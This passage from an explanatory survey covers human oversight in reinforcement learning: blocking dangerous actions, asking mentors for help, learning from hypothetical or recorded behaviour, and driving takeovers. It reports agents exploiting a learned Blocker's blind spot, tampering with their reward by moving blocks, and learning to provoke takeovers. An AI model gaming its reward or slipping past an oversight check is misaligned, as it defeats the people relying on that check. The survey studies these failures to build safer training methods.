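An early version of the Blocker kept deaths very low at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looked different from the others, and the Blocker presumably did not classify it as dangerous. The agent is penalised only when it is blocked, so it could now gain points by dying without incurring a penalty. Its death rate rose almost to that of the agent without oversight. Agents exploit errors in a learned reward in much the same way.

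Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, then trained it again. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The correction came after thousands of deaths, though, and even at the lower rate, ten million frames would contain about 1,000 deaths. Saunders and colleagues also suggest bringing the person back at intervals, so that the Blocker can learn from the new situations a more skilled agent reaches.

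### How the hours of watching grow

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C with a simple product:

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here t_human is the average time a person needs for one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophic one. For Pong, t_human was 0.8 seconds, N_cat was 166 and ρ was 120. At those values, the person sees about 20,000 observations, which takes about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

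The ratio ρ was low because a fresh agent constantly heads for the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ climbed to about 100,000. Suppose the person had started with an agent that was already this careful, perhaps because it had practised on a similar game. The product would then be

$$0.8\ \text{s}\times 100{,}000\times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000\ \text{s}\approx 111\ \text{days}$$

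of watching without a break, or 333 eight-hour shifts, to teach one rule about the bottom of the screen. The better the agent already behaves, the more it costs to train a guard for it. For the same reason, an agent that learns faster can increase the human work, because it stops making instructive mistakes sooner.

Human oversight also takes longer when catastrophes are hard to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to find every ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing this would take a year or more. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years. People cannot go much faster, since they need at least 0.1 seconds per observation. A rater needs less time because the software can pick a few clips out of millions of recorded frames, while a guard has to watch all the uneventful ones.

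Saunders and colleagues concluded from these estimates that their implementation would not scale. They propose, among other remedies, agents that seek out catastrophes early, while the person is still alert, and rules that call on the person only when the agent is near danger or in an unfamiliar place. Such a rule would itself have to catch every new kind of catastrophe.

Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to train the Blocker with fewer labels. Their agent first learned to predict the effects of its actions and used the predictions to plan, which gave the Blocker more varied examples. They used two tiny tasks, one on a four-by-four grid with a fire in it and the other on an island surrounded by water. After a person had overseen 1,000 steps on the island, their Blocker judged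 89% of test cases correctly, compared with 78% for a Blocker trained on an ordinary agent's behaviour.

Prakash and colleagues' Blocker improved on the ordinary one mainly by making fewer needless blocks. They say it also caught a higher share of dangerous actions on average, but their figures for four sizes of training set average 98% for their Blocker and 98.5% for the ordinary one. The Blocker trained on 1,000 steps caught every dangerous action in the test, but when it guarded an agent on the island, the agent still caused 22 catastrophes, compared with 188 for a standard agent with no Blocker.

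### What a block can do that a later judgement cannot

A person who blocks actions before they take effect can prevent even the first catastrophe, whereas preference comparisons judge what the agent has already done. This advantage comes from timing, not from the quality of either learning algorithm. It exists only if the person recognises the danger in time and a safe action is still available.

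Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down to give the supervisor time to react, and chose only catastrophes that are "locally avoidable", meaning that a player can avert them at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle can always move up to avoid the catastrophe. Losing a point is not locally avoidable, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier, and by the end no move can save the point. To prevent that loss, the supervisor would have to spot the error when it happened, which requires skill at the game. Driving involves both kinds of danger, and real traffic can't be slowed down to give a supervisor more time.

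### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

The person in these experiments had to watch every action because nobody knew in advance which ones would need a veto. Theorists have studied agents that decide when to ask for help.

In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an agent faces T steps, and at each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ_t(s,a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s at step t, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The probability of surviving all T steps is the product of these numbers. With π_h as the mentor's policy, the agent's regret is the mentor's survival probability minus its own:

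$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\bigl(s_t,\pi_h(s_t)\bigr)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

The agent never observes μ_t. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps has a worst-case regret approaching 1, meaning the mentor is sure to survive and the agent is almost sure not to. For example, a road might have 10,000 stretches, each with its own correct action, left or right, that reveals nothing about the others. The agent takes a million steps at random places on the road and may ask 1,000 times. It has to guess on at least 9,000 stretches, and about half its guesses are wrong, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Even if a wrong action carries an average risk of death of only 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

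A guarantee becomes possible under three assumptions. The mentor must be reliable, since the theorem says only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. Finally, the mentor's choice in one state must be almost as safe in a similar state:

$$\bigl|\mu_t(s,\pi_h(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi_h(s'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

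where L is a constant. The algorithm predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers. It follows the prediction if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar state, and otherwise it asks. It also asks at random now and then to keep the predictions accurate. Good predictions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity rule limits the risk of each one. If n numbers describe a state, the total regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which is slower than T.

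An agent can survive without earning any reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to reward in environments where a wrong action can permanently cut the agent off from good states and nobody resets it. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so the comparison includes all the later reward an agent loses through an early mistake. It proves that an algorithm whose total excess risk over T steps never exceeds R loses at most (T+1)R in expected reward. With a total excess risk of 1% over 10,000 steps, the loss is at most about 100 out of a possible 10,000.

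Both the loss of reward and the number of questions now grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe the state. Plaut and colleagues concede that this is barely slower than T when n is large. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, 530,000 when n is 10, and more than 970,000 when n is 240, the number of distance readings in MetaDrive. These are upper bounds, and a better description of the state might need fewer numbers, but they offer little reason to expect savings in human time on realistic tasks. The agent must also measure perfectly how unfamiliar a state is. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and an imperfect measure would fail in places like the top of the Road Runner screen.

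An agent without a mentor can abstain in unfamiliar cases. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns only where it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic. This helps only if abstaining is harmless, which it isn't for a car moving at speed.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that doesn't need a measure of similarity. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a reward of −L, a large loss, as possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the value it predicts for its own best plan falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger a handover, because 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 = −1. The agent also hands over at random, less and less often, to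 learn from the mentor. Over T steps, the number of steps spent on these random handovers grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), regardless of how many numbers describe the state.

Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their mentor only has to know a safe action, whereas the overseer in Saunders and colleagues' scheme has to recognise every catastrophic one. They prove that the agent will never be the first to trigger a given kind of event if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles both the required L and the upper limit on how often the agent calls the mentor for safety. Complicated catastrophes are therefore harder to guard against, as they were for the Blocker. The agent also avoids harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones, and no computer could run its exact form.

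## Comparing imagined or recorded behaviour to avoid dangerous exploration

Preference-based learning needs clips of bad behaviour, but these can come from a computer's predictions or from old recordings, so the agent doesn't have to misbehave in the real environment. A rater can mark down a predicted crash, for example. This is the best answer to the objection that the approach is unsafe during training, and researchers have tried both sources.

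### Judging behaviour that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST. The software first uses recordings of the environment to train a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then uses this model to generate hypothetical behaviour, and a person labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns from the labels. The agent acts in the real environment only after the person is satisfied with the reward model.

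These labels are not segment comparisons, although Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could replace them. The reward for a step is the average of three fixed values, weighted by the probability p(c) that the reward model gives each label c:

$$\hat r=\sum_{c}p(c)\,R_c$$

In a navigation task, R was 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step with probabilities of 0.7 good, 0.2 neutral and 0.1 unsafe gets a reward of −0.3, so a 10% chance of danger is enough to deter the agent. In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues used 10 for good and −1 for unsafe to keep the car from driving too cautiously. With those values, a step with the same probabilities would get a reward of 6.9.

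The software searches for the hypothetical behaviour τ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\ln p(\tau)$$

where J measures how useful a label would be, p(τ) is how plausible the behaviour is under the dynamics model, and λ sets the balance between them. ReQueST uses four versions of J. One favours behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and another favours behaviour unlike anything already labelled. A third looks for low predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger. The last looks for high predicted reward, to expose mistakes that an agent would exploit. In the navigation task, for example, the early reward model wrongly predicted that moving past the goal was even better than reaching it. Labels on those positions corrected the error before any agent had exploited it.

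In the navigation task, a point moved across a square with a goal and a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training, and near the trap during the test. Methods that used feedback only on real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents got caught in it 75% of the time, while ReQueST's agent never got caught.

The test setup limits how much that result shows. The labels came from a simulated human, the researchers wrote the dynamics by hand, and a hypothetical step could put the point anywhere in the square, including inside the trap. The researchers also designed the test so that methods limited to real behaviour would struggle. When the test started from the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than those methods and sometimes did worse.

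In the racing game, the software had to learn the dynamics from a car driving at random. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that random driving can be unsafe. They argue that the harm occurs only once, because the same dynamics model can serve many later tasks, and they suggest using recordings of careful experts instead.

### A test with people in a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues took up that suggestion in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Their agent sees a simulated arena in the first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

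Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours, with instructions to cover it thoroughly and stay safe. Their recordings trained a dynamics model that predicts future images. The researchers used this model to generate short clips, and a contractor drew a curve under each clip, rating every moment from −1 to 1. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and turned negative near the edge. This "reward sketch" provides far more information than a choice between two clips.

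The first 500 sketches covered random behaviour, and another 200 covered behaviour with very high or very low predicted reward. The finished agent imagines 128 random sequences of 100 actions, carries out the first 50 actions of the best one, and then plans again.

| | Falls during training | Apples eaten per episode |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 3 to 20 times fewer than standard reinforcement learning, all by contractors | 2 of 3 |
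| Standard reinforcement learning | More than 900, even in the best case | 3 of 3 |
| Random actions | No training; fell in about half of test episodes | 1 of 3 |

The ratios imply that the contractors fell at least dozens of times. In a real workplace, those falls would injure people or wreck machines. Rahtz and colleagues say they made little effort to prevent such mistakes and expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero, but they didn't test this.

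They repeated the procedure without the recordings that contained unsafe states, and the agent was about as safe in the test. It could avoid a fall that was absent from its dynamics model's training data because the raters had given low ratings to being near the edge. This works only where danger can be seen coming. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe state becomes unsafe almost instantly.

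A second version of the arena tested whether an agent would tamper with its own reward. The distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed them apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and it hardly learned to collect apples. ReQueST's agent learned from the sketches rather than from this reward, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks. Only this agent could do the task, though it touched the blocks more often than it fell in the other arena.

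The safety gain required 160 person-hours for the recordings and 10 for the sketches, whereas Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed at most five hours per task. The recordings contain about 10 million environment steps, all under human control. Performance fell gradually with less data, and the benefit of extra sketches levelled off after about 250, so the dynamics model accounts for most of the human time. Reusing it for other tasks in the same arena would spread that time across them.

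The researchers also had to add a hand-written bonus to the reward, because an agent that maximised the sketched reward would stand beside an apple forever. The agent received a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. With the simpler labels of the original ReQueST, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost nothing to learn from.

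### Repairing an agent with old recordings

*Offline* methods don't use a dynamics model. They train on a fixed set of recordings, and the agent takes no steps in the environment until training ends.

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent that already performs well but behaves dangerously. It adjusts the agent with 100 safe recordings and only 20 unsafe ones, because dangerous behaviour is hard to collect in the real world. The researchers sorted the recordings by a known *cost*, a number that measures unsafe behaviour such as speeding, rather than by human judgement.

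The method borrows from direct preference optimisation, a technique for training language models that changes the policy directly and needs no separate reward model. For language models, a comparison involves two answers to the same prompt. PREFINE needs two actions in the same state, but recordings of robots rarely pass through exactly the same state twice. It therefore takes one action from a recording and draws the other from the agent's current policy. If the recording is safe, its action counts as the better one, a⁺, and the agent's as the worse one, a⁻. If the recording is unsafe, the roles are reversed. The method then calculates

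$$\Delta=\ln\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}$$

where π_ref is the policy before the adjustment. Δ grows as the new policy shifts probability from the worse action to the better one. With S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the loss is

$$L=-\mathbb E_{\text{safe}}\bigl[\ln S(\beta\Delta)+\lambda\ln\pi(a^+\mid s)\bigr]-\mathbb E_{\text{unsafe}}\bigl[\ln S(\beta\Delta)\bigr]$$

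Here β controls how strongly a comparison affects the policy, and λ, unlike in ReQueST, weights an imitation term that rewards the agent for copying the safe recordings. Before any adjustment, Δ is 0 and each comparison adds 0.69 to the loss. If the new policy doubles the probability of the better action and halves that of the worse one, Δ is ln 4, and with β = 1 the comparison adds 0.22.

A weakness of this method is that it counts the agent's own action as worse than the recorded one even when the agent's action is safe. Verma and colleagues found that the share of comparisons with such label errors fell during training from about 70% to 62% on a running task and from 54% to 38% on a walking task. The imitation term keeps these errors from ruining the policy. Without it, the agent's return collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps.

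Even so, PREFINE performed well on 12 simulated tasks. Costs are scaled so that 1 is the permitted limit. The original agents exceeded the limit on every task, with an average cost of 5.7. After PREFINE, the average was 0.4, and the cost remained above the limit on only one task, in which a car drives in a circle. Agents trained only by behaviour cloning on the safe recordings stayed within the limit on six tasks.

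Verma and colleagues report that the agents' average reward fell from 0.87 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is about the best in the recordings, yet they say the agents keep "expert-level" performance. The reward for one running robot stayed at 0.93, while the reward for a rolling ball dropped from 0.95 to 0.41.

PREFINE caused no harm during its own training, but it relied on recordings that researchers had produced by training many agents, some of them highly unsafe, in simulation. For a real car, the equivalent data would come from existing accident records or from new accidents.

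### Separate judgements of reward and cost

A single preference combines safety with every other consideration. Suppose one car reaches the exit quickly but clips a cone, and another arrives later without touching anything. If the rater prefers the slower car, the reward model learns that avoiding the cone matters more than the time saved. It may still assign a higher reward to hitting a cone when the time saved is larger, and an agent that can save enough time will then hit one.

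With separate judgements, the rater prefers the first car for its progress and labels it unsafe. The agent's task becomes a constrained one, in which it maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit b:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_\pi[\text{reward}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi[\text{cost}]\le b$$

A gain in speed then can't justify exceeding the limit. The limit can still allow some unsafe behaviour, and a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a cone from a pedestrian.

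Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, build such a method, PreSa, for recorded segments. Each pair comes with a preference about task progress and a safety label for each segment. PreSa trains the policy directly, without a reward model or a cost model, because errors in those models can add up over a long task. It gives each segment σ a score that compares the new policy with π_ref, here a policy cloned from the recordings:

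$$\psi(\sigma)=\beta\sum_t\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The predicted probability that a segment is safe is S(ψ(σ) − z), where z is the average score. If z is 0 and β is 1, this probability is 2/3 when the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to produce the segment's actions, and 0.95 when it is 19 times as likely. Fitting the safety labels therefore makes the policy more likely to produce safe segments and less likely to produce unsafe ones.

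The complete loss combines the preferences with this safety requirement:

$$L=\mathbb E\bigl[-\ln P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)\bigr]+\nu\,\mathbb E\bigl[w(y)\,(\delta-p(y\mid\sigma))\bigr]$$

P is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores like ψ in place of summed rewards, p(y|σ) is the predicted probability of the correct safety label y, and δ is the required average, 0.95 in some of the experiments. The weight w(y) corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe segments. The multiplier ν sets the penalty for unsafe behaviour, rising while the average is below δ and falling once it is above. The penalty therefore adjusts during training, whereas with a single preference the rater's choices fix it in advance. But because the requirement applies to an average, a rare kind of danger can stay mislabelled while the policy meets the requirement.

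With 10,000 pairs judged by a simulated human, PreSa kept the average cost within the limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks, while behaviour cloning on the segments labelled safe did so on 21. However, PreSa's failures were sometimes large. Its cost averaged 1.23 over 21 tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, which is above the limit, although it averaged 0.78 over the ten that Gong and colleagues selected for their main results. PreSa also earned less reward there than cloning did, 0.25 against 0.38.

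A smaller experiment used human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People judged progress and safety in separate sessions, and also gave a general preference that covered both. Evaluators who didn't know which method had produced each drive rated 85% of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 77% for an agent trained on the general preferences. Each method had three training runs with ten test drives per task, so the difference is about five drives in 60. The result favours separate judgements, but it doesn't show that they are a better use of a rater's time, because PreSa was trained on three judgements for each pair and the other agent on only one.

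### Dangers that remain

Planning with a dynamics model tends to select action sequences that the model wrongly predicts will go well. If the model predicts solid ground where there is a ditch, the route across the ditch may look like the best of the 128 imagined sequences. Small errors also build up. A model that makes a serious mistake on 1% of steps, independently, has only a 61% chance of getting through 50 steps without one. Rahtz and colleagues trained their model to predict many steps ahead, which helps, but their agent still carries out 50 actions before it plans again. That takes less than a second, but the agent can fall off the edge of the arena in that time.

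Offline methods similarly miss dangers that the recordings don't contain. Gong and colleagues prove that PreSa's average safety score on the recordings is close to its true average. For 20,000 segments and 95% confidence, the gap is at most about 0.01 plus a term for the flexibility of the policy class. The theorem doesn't support their conclusion that a policy that is safe on the recordings will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed. It assumes that new segments come from the same source as the recordings, but a changed policy takes the agent into different situations. For example, if no recording includes an icy road, adding more recordings of dry roads tightens the bound without teaching the agent about ice.

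The first live deployment is therefore still a test of whether the agent is safe. Rahtz and colleagues point out that without a simulator, the only way to measure an offline agent's safety is to run it. ReQueST allows developers to test the agent in the learned simulator first, but the simulator's errors carry over to the test. PreSa's driving agents were still unsafe in 15% of their test drives, which would be unacceptable on a real road. A person could watch the first drives and block dangerous actions, as in Saunders and colleagues' experiments, but these methods were supposed to avoid that monitoring.

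Language models long avoided most of this problem. When a model writes two answers for a rater to compare, even a terrible answer is harmless because it changes nothing outside the rater's screen. Once a model can run code, edit files or use the internet, its actions take effect before anyone compares the results. According to OpenAI's 2026 account of an incident, the company runs some training and evaluation tasks in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions and restrict their effects on the outside world. Exploration in a sandbox is safe only as long as those restrictions hold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that persistence gives a model that works on long tasks more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had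 not caught.

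## Taking the wheel in a driving simulator

When a person takes over a drifting car, they show the correct action in a situation the agent's mistake created. Recordings of good driving seldom include such situations, which is why behaviour cloning works badly once the car strays.

### Why small errors grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy π departs from the expert's policy π*, measured in the states the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost over T steps. Then

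$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, T²ε is 100. A 100-step drive can't go wrong on more than 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound grows with the square of the drive's length because one mistake can spoil every later step. Suppose the first wrong action puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive. On average, the car spends about 0.5 steps in the ditch on a 10-step drive and about 37 on a 100-step drive, roughly seventy times as many.

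A second bound applies if ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3 or less, the same error rate adds at most 3 × 100 × 0.01 = 3. If nobody can get the car out of the ditch, u is about as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

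The learner needs expert labels for the states it reaches itself to achieve a low error rate there. DAgger (dataset aggregation) collects these labels in rounds. The expert first demonstrates the task and the learner imitates. The learner then drives, and the expert gives the correct action for every state the learner reaches. DAgger adds these labels to all the earlier ones, retrains the policy on the whole set, and repeats. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as repeatedly answering whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies meets the second bound up to a constant. Here ε is the average error of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds.

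### Letting the person keep control

DAgger works better with a computer program as the expert than with a person. If the learner does all the driving, the person turns a wheel that has no effect, and people steer badly when they can't feel the car respond. DAgger can also use a weighted coin toss at each step to choose whose action the car carries out. Kelly and colleagues argue that the car then seems to respond late, and the person may overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when they try to steady an aircraft. Giving the person more of the steps helps, but the data then look more like ordinary demonstrations, with fewer of the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

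HG-DAgger gives the person uninterrupted control from when they take over until they hand it back. This should produce better but fewer labels. The DAgger theorem assumes a label for every state the learner visits, so it does not directly cover HG-DAgger, which collects no labels while the learner drives.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. Every agent started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 human actions, and then trained on about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner controlled more of the steps, and Kelly and colleagues suspect the person's labels had got worse. They also trained policies on a real car, with a safety driver on board and virtual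 obstacles.

HG-DAgger also produces a danger threshold that could reduce monitoring. It trains several copies of the policy and records how much they disagree whenever the person takes over. The threshold is the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers, so it is based on a person's judgement instead of a programmer's guess. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a deployed car could use it to decide when to hand over to a more cautious controller.

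### Values without a reward

Unlike HG-DAgger, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), the system that Li and colleagues built, also learns from the agent's unaided steps and from the actions the person rejected. The environment gives it no reward, so it has to derive a Q-value from the takeovers. With a_n for the agent's proposed action, a_h for the person's and â for the one the car carried out, the software minimises

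$$\mathbb E\Bigl[I(s,a_n)\bigl(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\bigr)+\bigl(Q(s,\hat a)-y\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$$y=\gamma\,\mathbb E\bigl[Q(s',a')-\alpha\ln\pi(a'\mid s')\bigr]$$

The first term applies only during takeovers, when I is 1. It raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the action the agent proposed. The second term is temporal-difference learning, which pulls the value of each step towards the discounted value of the next state s′ and so passes the person's judgement back to earlier steps, including those nobody corrected. The part with α rewards the agent for varying its actions, so that it explores whatever the person allows.

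An agent that only maximised these values would learn to provoke takeovers, as the ablation with the car that steered for the road's edge showed. HACO therefore charges for them:

$$C(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions. If the agent steers hard right and the person steers hard left, the cost is 2. If both brake, the cost is 0, so the agent is not penalised if it was already correcting itself when a slow person stepped in. The formula ignores the strength of the actions, so the cost is also 0 when the agent brakes lightly and the person brakes hard. HACO applies the cost only at the first step of each takeover. It estimates the total future cost with a second value function and trains the policy to maximise the first value minus the second.

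Li and colleagues compared HACO with several alternatives in MetaDrive experiments with real people. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) is an imitation method that gives extra weight to takeover steps. SAC and PPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, trained here on a reward that included a crash penalty.

| Method | Steps under human control | Total steps | Violations in training | Test success |
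|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 8,316 | 30,000 | 30 | 0.83 |
| IWR | At least 30,000 | 50,000 | 77 | 0.64 |
| HG-DAgger | At least 30,000 | 50,000 | 38 | 0.04 |
| Behaviour cloning | 36,000 | 36,000 | Not reported | 0.01 |
| SAC | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.82 |
| PPO | 0 | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 0.69 |

The comparison with cloning is the most informative because the two methods used similar amounts of human time. The cloned agent learned from about an hour of expert driving and almost never reached its destination. HACO needed about 50 minutes of supervision, and the person steered for roughly a quarter of that time. The results for HG-DAgger and IWR are weaker evidence because each comes from a single run. Both methods also began with 30,000 steps of demonstrations, because 10,000 or 20,000 had not been enough to teach basic driving.

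How a person intervenes also affects the result. When the supervisor took over rarely and then drove for a long stretch, test success fell to 0.40, again in one run. In CARLA, another driving simulator, HACO trained for 8,000 steps, or about ten minutes, and PPO for 500,000. Both succeeded on 35% of routes in an unfamiliar town. HACO had 12 violations per test episode, compared with 81 for PPO, but that is still too many for safe deployment.

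### Fixed labels for good and bad actions

The first term in HACO's loss has no minimum, because the software can always lower it by pushing the two values further apart. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give the values fixed targets instead. Their method, PVP, dates from 2023. During a takeover, it labels the person's action +1 and the agent's rejected action −1:

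$$L_{\text{PV}}=\mathbb E\bigl[(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2+(Q(s,a_n)+1)^2\bigr]$$

Multiplied out, this contains HACO's difference, doubled, plus the squares of both values, which stop them from growing without limit. A temporal-difference term again spreads the labels to other steps:

$$L_{\text{TD}}=\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Suppose that near the edge of the road, the agent would steer right, which it values at 0.4, but the person steers left, which the agent values at 0.1. If the software stores each value separately and moves it a fifth of the way to its target (1 for left, −1 for right), the value of left rises to 0.28 and the value of right falls to 0.12. After this one correction, the agent prefers left.

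One step earlier, the agent had driven straight on and nobody objected, so that action has no label. Suppose its value is 0. With γ = 0.99, its target is 0.99 × 0.28, or about 0.28, and the same update raises it to about 0.06. After many updates, the person's action approaches +1, the step before it 0.99, and a step ten places earlier about 0.90. (In the full method, the temporal-difference term also acts on the person's own steps and pulls their values a little away from +1.)

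Because the formula uses the value of the best action in the next state, it passes +1 backwards but not −1. The steps in which the car drifted before the person reacted therefore receive no penalty of their own. The agent learns to avoid them only if its neural network generalizes the takeover penalty to them.

Peng and colleagues tried the seemingly simpler method of giving rewards of +1 and −1 and running an ordinary algorithm, but the agent learned nothing useful. The car never carries out the rejected action, so nobody knows which state would have followed, and the algorithm can't learn from the −1. Only the +1 remains, and the agent earns it by driving badly until the person takes over.

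### Results by task and control device

PVP makes two further changes. Takeovers become rare as the agent improves, so every training batch takes half its steps from human driving and half from the agent's. The agent's policy is also deterministic, because supervisors found jittery cars exhausting to watch. In CARLA, the success rate was 0.73 for the full method, 0.33 without balanced batches and 0.20 with a stochastic policy, although each reduced version ran only once.

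In MetaDrive, Peng and colleagues had people supervise 40,000 steps with each of three control devices.

| Device | Method | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Crashes per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | PVP | 10,300 | 12 | 1.54 | 0.81 |
| Wheel | HACO | 21,200 | 42 | 1.45 | 0.36 |
| Gamepad | PVP | 7,400 | 21 | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| Gamepad | HACO | 28,400 | 55 | 1.97 | 0.00 |
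| Keyboard | PVP | 14,600 | 76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Keyboard | HACO | 19,200 | 130 | 1.65 | 0.14 |

PVP works with all three devices, while HACO's performance depends much more on the device. Peng and colleagues explain that people push a gamepad's stick to its limits, and HACO's unbounded values reinforce these extreme actions. But even with a wheel, HACO's success rate is 0.36, far below the 0.83 that Li and colleagues reported after fewer steps. The two studies used different training settings, including batches of 128 steps instead of 1,024, so PVP's lead over HACO may be partly due to tuning. Peng and colleagues also report the best version of each agent from throughout training, which favours every method in the table.

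The device also matters for safety during training. PVP had 1.9 crashes per thousand steps with a keyboard and 0.3 with a wheel. TD3, an ordinary algorithm that trained for a million steps with no supervisor, had 1.7. The controls limit how well a supervisor can protect the car, and even a person who drove the whole time with no agent involved had 1.3 crashes per thousand steps. With the wheel, PVP crashed least in training but most in testing, possibly because its agent saw fewer dangerous states. With so few runs, the result could also be chance.

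Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how often the supervised car does something the person would not want. Let m be the chance at each step that the person lets a bad action through, e the chance that the person's own action is bad, and ψ the share of steps under human control. The expected number of bad actions, discounted so that the next 100 or so steps count most when γ is 0.99, is at most

$$\frac{m+e\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

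With m = 0.001, e = 0.002 and ψ = 0.37, the limit is 0.17. When ψ drops to 0.05 later in training, the limit is 0.11, and nearly all of that comes from mistakes the person missed. By then the car's safety depends on the person still paying attention, which the theorem assumes.

Results on other tasks were similar. In CARLA, PVP needed 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them under human control. Its success rate was 0.73, compared with 0.60 for IWR, 0.47 for HG-DAgger and 0.40 for HACO, but IWR and HACO used less human steering. TD3 and PPO completed no routes after a million steps. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned to drive its test route in 16 minutes, with 1,200 of 20,000 steps under human control. TD3 needed 300,000 steps for similar performance. PVP also solved a small puzzle that the standard algorithm failed, in which the agent must find and open a door.

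Removing the temporal-difference term cut the success rate in MetaDrive from 0.86 to 0.22. Adding the environment's own reward did not help, with a success rate of 0.76 in a single run.

### How the supervisors felt

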